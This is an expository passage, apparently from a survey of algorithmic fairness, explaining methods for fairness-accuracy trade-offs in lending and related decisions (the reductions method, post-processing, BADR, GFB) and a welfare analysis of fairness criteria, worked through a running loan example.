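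In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) examine the limits of searching for such an algorithm. Once the outcomes of loans are known, anyone can write a rule that would have approved exactly the people who repaid. That rule would look better than the lender's, although nobody could have chosen it in advance, so comparisons need data that was not used to build the alternative. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a purely numerical definition will not work and that the legal test must also consider what search was reasonable. They find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search, but describe these limits as weak in a formal sense, so the difficulty of finding the best model is a poor reason not to look for a better one.

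## Algorithms for finding trade-offs and benchmark experiments that test them

The frontiers in the previous section apply to a lender that knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. A real lender has only records of past loans, so it must train a model on them while looking for good trade-offs. Programmers can intervene at three stages. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, *in-processing* changes the training itself, and *post-processing* adjusts the decisions made from the trained model's scores.

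### Weighted sums and limits

Training usually means minimizing a *loss*, a number that grows as predictions get further from the recorded outcomes. The simplest in-processing method adds a penalty to it and minimizes

prediction loss + w × unfairness.

The programmer picks a weight w, trains a model, and repeats with other weights to trace out a curve of trade-offs.

This fails on the loan example's straight frontier. As the previous section explained, the lender's profit drops directly from 42 to 36 once the lender values narrowing the gap in selection rates by one percentage point at more than 0.2 units of profit.

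The alternative is to optimize one objective and set limits on the others, which lets the lender reach the points in between.

Limits also work on frontiers that are not convex, where weighted sums can miss points altogether. Suppose a lender must choose one of three trained models and may not draw lots between them:

| Model | Profit | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 30 points |
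| 2 | 37 | 15 points |
| 3 | 36 | 0 points |

Model 2 is on the frontier because neither of the other models beats it on both counts. But a weighted sum ranks it above model 1 only if w is above 1/3, and above model 3 only if w is below 1/15, so no weight selects it. A limit of 15 points on the gap does select it. If lotteries were allowed, a coin flip between models 1 and 3 would earn 39 with an average gap of 15, and model 2 would no longer be on the frontier.

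Lotteries do not always make a frontier convex, because some metrics are ratios whose denominators depend on the decisions. Approving only B's 20 strong applicants gives a positive predictive value of 0.80, and approving everyone in B gives 0.48. A coin flip between the two rules gives 32 repayers from 60 loans on average, or 0.53, well below the midpoint of 0.64. Neural networks raise a different problem because their losses are not convex functions of the model's parameters. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) builds on a 1968 result about when weighted sums can recover the frontier. If the objectives are the losses of different groups, and all are convex and at least one is strictly convex, then varying the weights reaches or comes arbitrarily close to every point on the frontier. Logistic regression with the usual regularization meets this condition.

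### The reductions method

Most training software can minimize an average loss but cannot handle a limit on unfairness. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gets around this by turning the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones:

1. Set a multiplier for each fairness limit.
2. Train a model in which each decision has its own cost, with the multipliers built into the costs.
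3. Measure how far the model breaks each limit. Raise the multipliers on the limits it breaks and lower the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then return a lottery over the models trained along the way.

*Fair Regression* (2019) extends the method to predictions that can take many values and shows how the multipliers enter the costs. When the constraint is on selection rates, approving a member of group a adds λₐ/pₐ − Σλ to the cost, where λₐ is the group's multiplier, pₐ is its share of the population and Σλ is the sum of all the multipliers. With two groups of equal size and a single multiplier λ on A's excess, this adds λ to the cost of each approval in A and subtracts λ from the cost of each approval in B.

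Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 10 points. While λ is below 0.2, the trained model approves only the strong applicants, which leaves a gap of 30 points, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.2, the model also approves all 80 weak applicants in B. B's selection rate is then 100 percent against A's 50, a gap of 50 points in B's favor, so λ falls again. In the long run, the lottery uses the first rule about three quarters of the time and the second about a quarter. The average gap is then 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 50 = 10 points, and the average profit is 0.75 × 42 + 0.25 × 26 = 38, a compromise that no single weighted sum could reach.

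The drawback is that each weak applicant in B gets a loan with a probability of one in four, and might get a different answer by applying again. A variant called grid search avoids this by trying a fixed set of multipliers and keeping the best single model, but it has the same trouble with straight frontiers as any weighted sum. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of reference sheets on methods for reducing bias, says the method works with any learner that produces yes-or-no predictions. It adds that the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound the user enters. This happens because the method compares each group with the whole population. If A is 5 points above the average and B is 5 points below it, both are within a bound of 5, but the gap between them is 10.

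### Gradient and evolutionary search

A weighted sum fixes the weights in advance. *Multi-gradient descent* recalculates them at every step so that all objectives improve together. The gradient of an objective lists how fast it rises as each of the model's parameters increases. The method looks for the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With two gradients g₁ and g₂, the weight on the first is

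α = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / |g₁ − g₂|²,

cut off at 0 and 1.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a prediction-loss gradient of (2, 0) and an unfairness gradient of (−1, 1). Equal weights give the direction (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the loss but leaves unfairness unchanged. The formula for the shortest weighted average puts a weight of α = 0.4 on the loss gradient, which gives the direction (0.2, 0.6). A small step against that direction lowers both at the same rate. When the shortest average is zero, no small step improves every objective, and the search stops. The stopping point depends on the starting point, so tracing a frontier takes many runs or an extra rule that steers each run to a different part of it. The method also needs smooth objectives. A selection rate jumps whenever an applicant crosses the cut-off, so programmers replace it with a smooth approximation.

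*Evolutionary search* needs no gradients. It starts with a population of random candidates and measures each one on every objective. It discards candidates that another one beats, favors survivors in thinly populated parts of the frontier, and makes new candidates by combining survivors and changing them at random. For the lender, a candidate could be the number of weak applicants to approve in A and the number to approve in B. The pair (10, 10) earns 38 with a gap of 30 points, and (0, 20) earns 38 with a gap of 10, so the first is discarded. A random change to the second might produce (0, 25), which earns 37 with a gap of 5 and survives.

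This works for any metric and any shape of frontier, including the three-model example above. However, it can take thousands of evaluations, and training a model for each one takes a lot of computation. When thousands of candidates are compared on the same few hundred records, some will also look fair and accurate by chance, so the frontier needs checking on fresh data.

### The frontier of group losses

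Tanji and colleagues instead use weighted sums of each group's loss, so a model is efficient if no other model predicts better for one group without predicting worse for another. They trained logistic regressions to predict employment from three samples of US census data, with men and women as the groups, and gradually raised a penalty on individual unfairness. On all three samples, the penalized models moved well away from the frontier of efficient models.

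Their alternative, BADR, has two levels. The lower level minimizes a weighted sum of the group losses, which keeps the model on the frontier when the losses are strongly convex. The upper level searches for the group weights that give the best value of a chosen fairness metric. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Improve the model slightly under the current weights.
2. Update an estimate of how the fairness metric would respond to a change in the weights.
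3. Shift the weights in the direction that lowers unfairness, keeping their sum at 1.

Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with other ways of setting the weights. The classification results average 102 census datasets, and the regression results average ten random splits of each of four datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | Individual unfairness | Regression error | Unfairness by demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
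| BADR | 0.763 | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| Equal group weights | 0.764 | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| Minimize the worst group's loss | 0.763 | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.07 |
| Train on one group only | 0.759 | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.02 |

BADR reduced unfairness by 14 percent in classification and 21 percent in regression compared with equal weights. Accuracy hardly changed, and regression error rose by about 2 percent. The search can miss the best weights because the fairness metric often had several local minima as the weights varied.

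Every method in the table stays on the frontier of group losses, so the comparison does not show whether BADR is fairer than a penalty or an adjustment after training. A penalized model that leaves this frontier may have a smaller fairness gap than any model on it. Such a model is inefficient only if the gap does not count as an objective. In the loan example, the most profitable rule makes the fewest errors in both groups, so the frontier is a single point. BADR would have to return that rule, with its gap of 30 points, whatever metric the lender chose. BADR can help only when no single model has the lowest loss for both groups, which is often the case with simple models.

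### Adjustment after training

Post-processing puts the theory of group-specific cut-offs into practice:

1. Train the most accurate score possible, ignoring fairness.
2. On separate data, calculate each group's error rates at every cut-off.
3. Choose the cut-offs, or lotteries between cut-offs, that give the best performance within the chosen limit on unfairness.
4. Apply them to new applicants.

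Changing the limit means repeating only step 3, which takes little computing time. But the lender needs to know each applicant's group when it decides, and the law may forbid using that information.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) traced much of the apparent improvement over simple postprocessing to two errors in the comparisons. Many researchers had assumed that such a simple method must lose more accuracy than necessary, and proposed alternatives.

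The first is comparing methods at different levels of fairness. Standard software for post-processing usually equalized error rates exactly, while the rival methods only came close. With selection rates, the equivalent would be comparing a new method that earns 38 with a 10-point gap to post-processing that earns 36 with no gap, even though post-processing would also earn 38 if it were allowed the same gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote step 3 as a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently, so that post-processing can meet any limit on the gap.

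The second error is comparing methods that start from models of different quality. A new fairness method may get better results only because it uses a stronger learner. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with *unprocessing*, which keeps a finished fair model's scores but chooses the cut-offs that maximize accuracy with no fairness limit. This produces an unconstrained version of the model, which they can compare with other unconstrained models on equal terms.

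They tested the idea on a medical expenditure survey and on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, such as predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The census tasks had 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and the main tests compared four racial groups. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. For each task, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. The fairness methods included both versions of the reductions method. They then unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate on validation data, and adjusted only that model's cut-offs.

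On the test data, the adjusted versions of that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of unfairness. The two pre-processing methods did poorly. The lottery version of the reductions method was among the best of the other methods, but it took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it built on. Some fairness methods produced slightly more accurate models than ordinary training, perhaps because of the extra computation. This isn't evidence against post-processing, because a lender can adjust the cut-offs on such a model's scores too.

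The finding is consistent with the theorem that adjusting a nearly perfect probability estimate is nearly optimal. Good learning algorithms probably come close to such estimates on large tables of census data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where the estimates may be less accurate.

### Changing the trade-off later

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, want to keep the main convenience of post-processing, which is that an institution can adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy after training. They give the hypothetical example of a company that cannot afford to retrain its large language model when regulators tighten the fairness rules after launch. Their experiments use much smaller classifiers, on both image and tabular data.

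Their method, GFB, changes the scores before anyone adjusts the cut-offs. Some people receive different decisions under the fairest rule and the most accurate one. As the lender relaxes its limit on the gap in selection rates, the cut-offs move away from their fairest positions, and these people's decisions switch one by one to those of the most accurate rule. Each switch raises expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, where p is the person's true probability of the outcome. If many of these people have scores close to the fairest cut-off, a small relaxation recovers most of the lost accuracy. GFB therefore trains a transformation of the inputs both to predict well and to gather these people's scores near the fairest cut-off. After training, a quick search finds the cut-offs for any limit.

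Sakata and Fukuchi compared the resulting curves by *hypervolume*, the area between a curve and a fixed point that represents poor accuracy and a large gap. A larger area is better. FairBayes is ordinary post-processing, while EPO and FairBiNN need a newly trained model for each trade-off. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Dataset | FairBayes | EPO | FairBiNN | GFB |
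|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.773 ± 0.060 | 0.692 ± 0.045 | 0.820 ± 0.005 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.820 ± 0.020 | 0.846 ± 0.024 | 0.888 ± 0.024 | 0.858 ± 0.025 |
| Adult (income) | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.724 ± 0.072 | 0.755 ± 0.055 | 0.801 ± 0.038 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 0.760 ± 0.084 | 0.819 ± 0.060 | 0.841 ± 0.074 | 0.816 ± 0.038 |

GFB clearly beats ordinary post-processing on CelebA. On the two tabular datasets, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. GFB ranks first on all four datasets under a second measure, which penalizes poor points anywhere on a curve, but its lead over FairBayes on Adult is negligible (0.251 against 0.253, where lower is better).

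These results are consistent with Cruz and Hardt's. Adjusting the cut-offs of a good score leaves little room for improvement on tabular data, but training with the adjustment in mind can help on images. Another difference is that Cruz and Hardt equalized error rates, while Sakata and Fukuchi equalized selection rates. GFB does not yet handle equalized odds or more than two groups.

### Public programs with few places

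Benchmarks like these test predictions that nobody acts on. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) covers four projects on programs that can help only a limited number of people. Three were partnerships with governments, and the fourth used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

| Program | What the model selects | Groups compared |
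|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of being jailed | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| Dropout prevention in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of leaving school | Students old for their grade and others |
| Support for classroom fundraising in the US | 1,000 projects at risk of missing their goal | High-poverty schools and others |

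They measured performance by precision (also called positive predictive value), the share of those selected who had the need. They measured fairness by the ratio of one group's recall, or true positive rate, to another's. To equalize recall, they chose a separate cut-off for each group while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs using one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a real program would have to.

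Without adjustment, recall was about 50 percent higher for white people in the mental health program, and the disparity reached 250 percent in El Salvador. Adjusting the cut-offs greatly reduced the disparities, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any program. None of these changes was statistically significant. Small studies often miss real effects, so the lack of significance is weak evidence on its own, but a change of at most one point is also small in practical terms.

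Rodolfa and colleagues also tried a more elaborate adjustment, choosing the best model separately for each group. For Hispanic people, who made up about 11 percent of the Kansas data, this left larger disparities than adjusting a single model, probably because a model can look best on a small group by luck. When they resampled the data so that the group made up more than 20 percent, the problem went away.

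Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity explains why equalizing recall reduced precision so little. In the loan example, suppose the lender can make only 36 loans. It has 70 strong applicants, so it can give 20 loans to strong applicants in A and 16 to strong applicants in B. Recall is then 0.27 in both groups, and precision is 0.80, the highest possible. The lender can equalize recall without losing precision up to 45 loans, when it runs out of strong applicants in B. With 70 loans, it would have to replace about 15 strong applicants in A with weak ones in B to keep recall equal, and precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.71. The four programs show that the trade-off can be negligible when places are scarce, but they are much weaker evidence about lending or bail, where a large share of people may get a favorable decision.

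### Several criteria within a tolerance

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, but an institution might accept a difference of a few percentage points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examine how far such a tolerance makes it possible to satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

They start with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If two groups have the same error rates, their accuracies differ by the difference in base rates times |FPR − FNR|. A tolerance of γ on accuracy permits a difference of γ. Letting each error rate differ by γ as well can offset another γ. The three tolerances can therefore hold together if

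difference in base rates × |FPR − FNR| ≤ 2γ.

The lender's base rates differ by 0.12. With a tolerance of 0.01, about 31 percent of all possible pairs of error rates qualify. With a tolerance of 0.05, 97 percent do, and at 0.06 they all do. But many of these pairs are useless or unachievable. For example, a model with almost no errors would qualify, but the lender doesn't have the data to build one.

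When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with predictive values, they found no simple formula and counted solutions by computer, on a grid with steps of one percentage point. Over all combinations of base rates, the number of solutions rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.1.

They then turned to five real datasets, which gave 32 combinations of a prediction task and a grouping. For each, they asked whether some list of people existed that kept the false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values of the groups close together. In the main test, 30 percent of the people on each list had to be wrong choices. For 29 of the 32 combinations, at least one length of list worked:

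| Prediction task | Groups | Largest difference in base rates | Workable lists, as a share of all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Sex | 3 points | All lengths |
| Long commute, US | Race | 21 points | 5 to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Sex | 45 points | 5 to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Sex | 6 points | None |
| German exam, Ukraine | Urban or rural | 18 points | None |

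The two exams fail even though their base rates differ less than those for commuting or diabetes. Bell and colleagues found the criteria easier to combine when base rates were near 50 percent, and few students had the outcome in these exams.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the program that searched for the lists was given everyone's true outcome and so could pick exactly the right number of correct and incorrect choices from each group. Bell and colleagues point out that some function must produce each list, but a lender would have to find that function before it knew who would repay. They leave finding such models to later work.

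Short lists also meet a tolerance on rate differences too easily. If the lender made only three loans, all to strong applicants in A, the true positive rates would differ by 4 points and the false positive rates by 1.5. Both differences are within a tolerance of 5 points, although nobody in B got a loan. A ratio, like the one Rodolfa and colleagues used, would show the disparity.

### Side effects on other criteria

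A method that improves one criterion may worsen another that nobody measured. If the lender made 70 loans with equal recall in both groups, its positive predictive value would be 0.80 in group A but only 0.63 in group B. Rodolfa and colleagues leave balancing several metrics to future research, so the small losses they find in overall precision do not rule out such side effects.

Elzayn and Goldin looked for such effects in the COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing datasets, using their accounting identity, which links miscalibration, imbalance and squared error. In the first experiment, they trained four kinds of model and gradually added more input features. Total unfairness fell as the predictions improved, closely following the identity. Because the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that estimates from ordinary samples are good enough to use it.

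The second experiment, which is more informative, tested the reductions method with five fairness criteria, along with several pre-processing and post-processing methods from a standard software library. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other. They also tended to make the predictions less accurate, which raised the total. A logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance showed the same pattern as the penalty grew.

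Elzayn and Goldin penalized only one part of the imbalance measure, the gap between groups among people who had the outcome. The gap among people who did not have it sometimes shrank too, but on COMPAS it reversed, putting the opposite group at a disadvantage. Results on one dataset are therefore a poor guide to what the same penalty will do on another.

### Reasons for conflicting results

Some of these studies report almost no trade-off and others report a clear one, often because they are designed to answer different questions. On the lender's frontier, for example, limiting the gap in selection rates to 30 percentage points does not reduce profit, while limiting it to zero reduces profit by 14 percent. Two studies of the same applicants would therefore reach opposite conclusions only because they set these different limits.

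The metric can matter even more. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, describe their measure of separation as an average of absolute differences in error rates. But their formula adds the two differences before taking the absolute value:

½ × |(FPR in A − FPR in B) + (FNR in A − FNR in B)|.

Differences of opposite sign therefore cancel. The lender's most profitable rule has a false positive rate 0.17 higher in A than in B and a false negative rate 0.33 lower, so the formula gives 0.08. Cruz and Hardt's measure takes the largest single difference, which is 0.33. If a lender approved everyone in A and nobody in B, the formula would give a perfect score of 0, while Cruz and Hardt's measure would give 1, the worst possible score.

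Small datasets make measured differences between groups noisy. German Credit has 1,000 records, so a 30 percent test set has 300 people. Suppose 140 of them are people from one group who would repay a loan, and 70 are people from the other group who would. If the true positive rate were really 0.8 in both groups, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 11 points about one time in twenty. Many reported improvements are smaller than that. The census tasks that Cruz and Hardt used have test sets of more than 100,000 people, so this error is very small, at least for large groups.

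The older datasets have other weaknesses. Adult, which has about 49,000 records from the 1990s, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. No lender or court makes that decision, and a different income threshold would change the base rates and therefore the conflict between criteria. ACSIncome, a newer census dataset with 1.6 million records from 2018, has the same kind of artificial prediction task. COMPAS records new arrests, which may reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. If the records are biased, a benchmark can miss real improvements, as in the earlier example of mislabeled repayers.

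Studies that use the same dataset may compare different groups. In German Credit, Tanji and colleagues compare men with women, while Elzayn and Goldin compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. Most benchmark studies also split one batch of records at random into training and test data, so the people in the test data resemble those in the training data more closely than next year's applicants would. Of the experiments described here, only Rodolfa and colleagues' tested whether cut-offs chosen in one period still reduced disparities in the next.

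## Welfare analysis of algorithmic decisions

The experiments in the previous section measured each model's performance and the gaps between groups. A regulator cannot tell from those measurements whether a loan leaves the borrower better or worse off. A borrower who repays may keep a car and a job and build a credit record, while one who defaults may lose the car and struggle to borrow for years. Welfare analysis puts a value on such effects for each person and uses a welfare function to combine the values.

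### Borrowers' welfare in the loan example

Suppose that a borrower gains 1 from repaying and loses L from defaulting, and that a refusal changes nothing. An applicant who repays with probability p then gains, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

from a loan. This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). If default costs 2, the borrower's break-even point is 0.67, so a loan is worth 0.4 to a strong applicant (one at 0.8) and −0.8 to a weak one (at 0.4). If default costs 0.5, the break-even point is 0.33, and a loan is worth 0.7 and 0.1. The table adds up these values for the most profitable way to meet each criterion:

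| Rule | Profit | A, default costs 2 | B, default costs 2 | A, default costs 0.5 | B, default costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 42 | 20 | 8 | 35 | 14 |
| Equal selection rates | 36 | 20 | −16 | 35 | 17 |
| Equal opportunity | 34 | 20 | −24 | 35 | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 28 | 11.4 | 3.4 | 20 | 14.6 |

To equalize selection rates, the lender makes 30 extra loans to weak applicants in B. These loans move B's total welfare from 8 to −16 if each default lowers welfare by 2, and from 14 to 17 if each default lowers it by 0.5. The selection rates are the same in both cases, so every fairness metric from the earlier sections has the same value in both. The extra loans lower B's welfare if the loss from a default is more than two thirds of the gain from a repayment, and raise it if the loss is smaller. Equal opportunity requires 40 extra loans, so it does more harm than equal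 selection rates in the first case and more good in the second.

If default costs 2, equalized odds makes the lender, group A and group B all worse off than they would be with no constraint, because the lender refuses strong applicants in A and lends to a few weak ones in B.

### From utilitarianism to maximin

A *utilitarian* welfare function adds up everyone's well-being. A *prioritarian* function gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's well-being. A *maximin* function counts only the well-being of the worst-off person. Suppose one policy gives two people a well-being of 2 each and another gives them 1 and 3. The utilitarian function ranks the policies equally, while the other two rank the equal split higher. If the second policy gives 1 and 4 instead, the utilitarian function ranks it higher, and so does the square-root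 function (1 + 2 is more than 1.41 + 1.41), but the maximin function still ranks the equal split higher.

The *alpha-fairness* family joins these views in one formula. If person i has well-being uᵢ, overall welfare is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

A small gain to someone with well-being u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. At α = 0, all gains count equally, which is utilitarianism. At α = 1, a gain counts twice as much for someone with half the well-being, and at α = 2 it counts four times as much. As α grows without limit, the welfare function approaches maximin. Setting α = 1 also gives the bargaining solution that John Nash derived from axioms in 1950. Engineers use this family of welfare functions to share capacity in telecommunications networks.

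Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, asked when a planner who maximizes this function would choose parity between groups. They assume a fixed number of places, and show that the planner should give them to the people whose selection raises W the most. The formula needs positive values, so each person must start from some positive baseline. Suppose that members of A start at 2 and members of B at 0.5, and that default costs 0.5. A loan then raises W by these amounts:

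| Applicant | Well-being without and with a loan | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, B | 0.5 and 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| Strong, A | 2.0 and 2.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Weak, B | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Weak, A | 2.0 and 2.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With 70 loans to give, a planner with α at 0 or 1 picks the 70 strong applicants, just as the profit-maximizing lender does. A planner with α = 2 gives all 70 loans to B. The best choice switches at an α of about 1.35, and equal selection rates for A and B are among the best choices only at that exact value.

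The change is less abrupt in Chen and colleagues' own model, where the benefits of selection vary smoothly within each group. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rises gradually with α and may equal the other group's at some point. In one of their scenarios, which could describe mortgages that end in eviction, selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, so that group's selection rate approaches but never exceeds two thirds as α grows. A loan that lowers someone's expected well-being lowers W for every α, so no degree of concern for the worst off justifies the 30 extra loans when default costs 2.

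Chen and colleagues conclude that alpha fairness can justify equal selection rates or equal opportunity under certain conditions but often requires departing from both. They find predictive parity of limited use. These conclusions depend on the baselines as well as on α. If both groups started at 2, no value of α would put B's weak applicants ahead of A's strong ones.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

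A well-known way to decide among these functions is to imagine choosing the rules of a society without knowing who you will be in it. The economist John Harsanyi used this device in the 1950s to defend utilitarianism, and the philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend giving priority to the worst off.

Harsanyi supposed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected well-being, which amounts to maximizing the average. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 200 applicants would then expect 0.245 from the profit-maximizing rule and 0.26 from equal selection rates if default costs 0.5. If it costs 2, the figures are 0.14 and 0.02. (Harsanyi also proved a separate theorem about combining preferences, which belongs to the next section.)

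Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, express Harsanyi's and Rawls's views in one formula. The chooser maximizes Σ pᵢ φ(uᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance of being person i, uᵢ is that person's utility and φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, the result is Harsanyi's average. If φ is concave, the chooser dislikes the risk of ending up badly off and so prefers more equal outcomes. Extreme risk aversion gives maximin, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off person. Rawls, however, based his case on the argument that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities, rather than on extreme risk aversion. He also applied his principle to the basic institutions of a society, so it is an uncertain guide to one lender's cut-off.

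The results also depend on whether the chooser considers individuals or groups. If default costs 0.5 and everyone starts from the same baseline, maximin among individuals ranks the lender's usual rule and equal selection rates equally, because some applicants get no loan under either. Liang and Lu describe a two-stage version in which the chooser first learns their group and is averse to risk only at that stage. The choice then depends on group averages, and equal selection rates do better because they raise B's average from 0.14 to 0.17.

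Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, used the veil to build a welfare measure that programmers can add as a constraint when training a model to minimize prediction loss. They found that requiring a minimum level of welfare often limited inequality between individuals too.

### Delayed effects on a disadvantaged group

The calculations so far include only a loan's one-time effect on well-being. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) applied similar calculations to credit scores, which affect whether a person can borrow next time. Repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and refusal leaves it unchanged. They measured the effect on a group as the average change in its members' scores.

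Plotting that average against the group's selection rate gives what Liu and colleagues call the *outcome curve*. The lender approves the most promising applicants first, so each further loan helps less than the one before, and the curve rises to a peak and then falls. If default costs 2 in the loan example, B's curve looks like this:

| Selection rate in B | Total change for B | Regime |
|---|---|---|
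| 0% | 0 | No change |
| 20% | 8 | Peak, and the lender's own choice |
| 25% | 4 | Relative harm |
| 30% | 0 | No change |
| 50% | −16 | Active harm |

*Relative harm* means the group does worse than it would under profit maximization, and *active harm* means its average score falls. If the penalty for default is only 0.5, the curve rises all the way to 100 percent, so every extra loan helps.

Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing lender never causes active harm if every loan that is profitable on average also helps the borrower on average. They consider this assumption realistic because a bank loses the whole loan in a default but earns only the interest if the borrower repays. The assumption fails when a borrower loses 2 by defaulting, because a loan to someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying would then earn the lender 0.2 on average but leave the borrower 0.2 worse off. This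 problem does not arise in the loan example only because nobody in it has such a score.

Equal selection rates and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending partly on the size of the disadvantaged group. Equal selection rates harm B when default costs 2 because lending more to B is cheaper for the lender than lending less to A. If B were more than three times as large as A, the lender would cut its lending to A instead, and B's borrowers would be unaffected. Liu and colleagues show that small groups are most at risk of overlending, since a lender will not change its policy toward a large majority to match a small minority.

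Neither criterion is always safer. Equal opportunity does more harm than equal selection rates in the loan example, but Liu and colleagues describe conditions under which it avoids active harm and equal selection rates do not, such as when the two groups' score distributions are identical except that one is shifted downward. Equal opportunity can also make a lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint. Suppose B had 30 applicants with a 0.9 probability of repaying and 70 with a probability of 0.05. An unconstrained lender would approve 30 percent of B and 50 percent of A, but B's true positive rate would be 0.89 against A's 0.67. The cheapest way for the lender to equalize the rates would be to refuse about seven of B's 30 good applicants.

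Measurement error makes both criteria more attractive, because a constraint can offset faulty records or a lender's underestimate of a group's chances of repaying. Suppose B's weak applicants really had a 0.7 chance of repaying. Even with a default cost of 2, the 30 extra loans would then add 3 to B's welfare instead of reducing it by 24.

Liu and colleagues propose a more direct alternative, maximizing the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting the lender's loss of profit. With a budget of 6, the lender would make 30 extra loans in B if default costs 0.5 and none if it costs 2. The approach requires a good model of how loans change people's lives. Simulations with US credit scores from 2003 matched the theory, but the researchers assumed the effects of repayment and default instead of observing them. Their model also covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal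 as harmless.

### When a fairer policy pays off later

The changes that loans cause can also help the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, start with policies that are on the Pareto frontier before anyone has received a loan. They then compare the policies again, each on the population it produces, and ask whether a fairer policy can now be better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group.

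A lender can lose later profit by refusing applicants near its break-even point. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default loses it 1. An applicant has a 0.5 chance of repaying a first loan, and their chance of repaying the next one rises to 0.6 if they repay and falls to 0.4 if they default. The first loan earns nothing on average. Half the time, though, the borrower repays, and a second loan then earns an expected 0.2. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses a second loan. Making the first loan therefore adds an expected 0.1 in later profit.

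Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in such circumstances there is always a level below which the weight on fairness is too low, if fairness means lowering the rejection burden of the worse-off group. For every policy with a weight below that level, a fairer policy later does at least as well on both counts and better on one. If fairness instead means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also cut lending to the advantaged group. The result then needs two more conditions: the lender's gains from the disadvantaged group must outweigh its losses from the advantaged group, and the gap must not reverse.

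The theorem does not extend to the loan example, where nobody is near 0.5 and each extra loan has a clear initial cost. The theorem also compares policies only after the population has changed, so a lender would have to weigh any early losses against the later gains.

An improvement for the lender can also hide harm to borrowers. Suppose the lender cares about accuracy, and repayment leaves an applicant's probability of repaying a future loan at 0.5, while default lowers it to 0.2. After a default, refusing the applicant is correct 80 percent of the time, up from 50 percent, so the lender's decisions are more accurate because the borrower's prospects are worse. Valdrighi and colleagues find that this can happen whenever the lender counts wrongful refusals as losses. If it counts no loss from refusals, as in a simple profit calculation, its gains at the margin come from repayment.

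### Parity constraints that leave every group worse off

A fairness constraint can also hurt everyone even when default harms no one. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, measure a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a favorable decision. They show that a decision-maker who always prefers the classifier with the smaller fairness gap will sometimes choose one that leaves both groups and the decision-maker worse off. This violates the *Pareto principle*, that a change everyone prefers is an improvement.

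The loan example contains such a case. Suppose the lender cannot use group membership and must have the same overall error rate in A and B. As an earlier section explained, the lender then does best by refusing a third of the strong applicants in both groups. Approvals fall from 50 to 33 in A and from 20 to 13 in B, and profit falls from 42 to 28.

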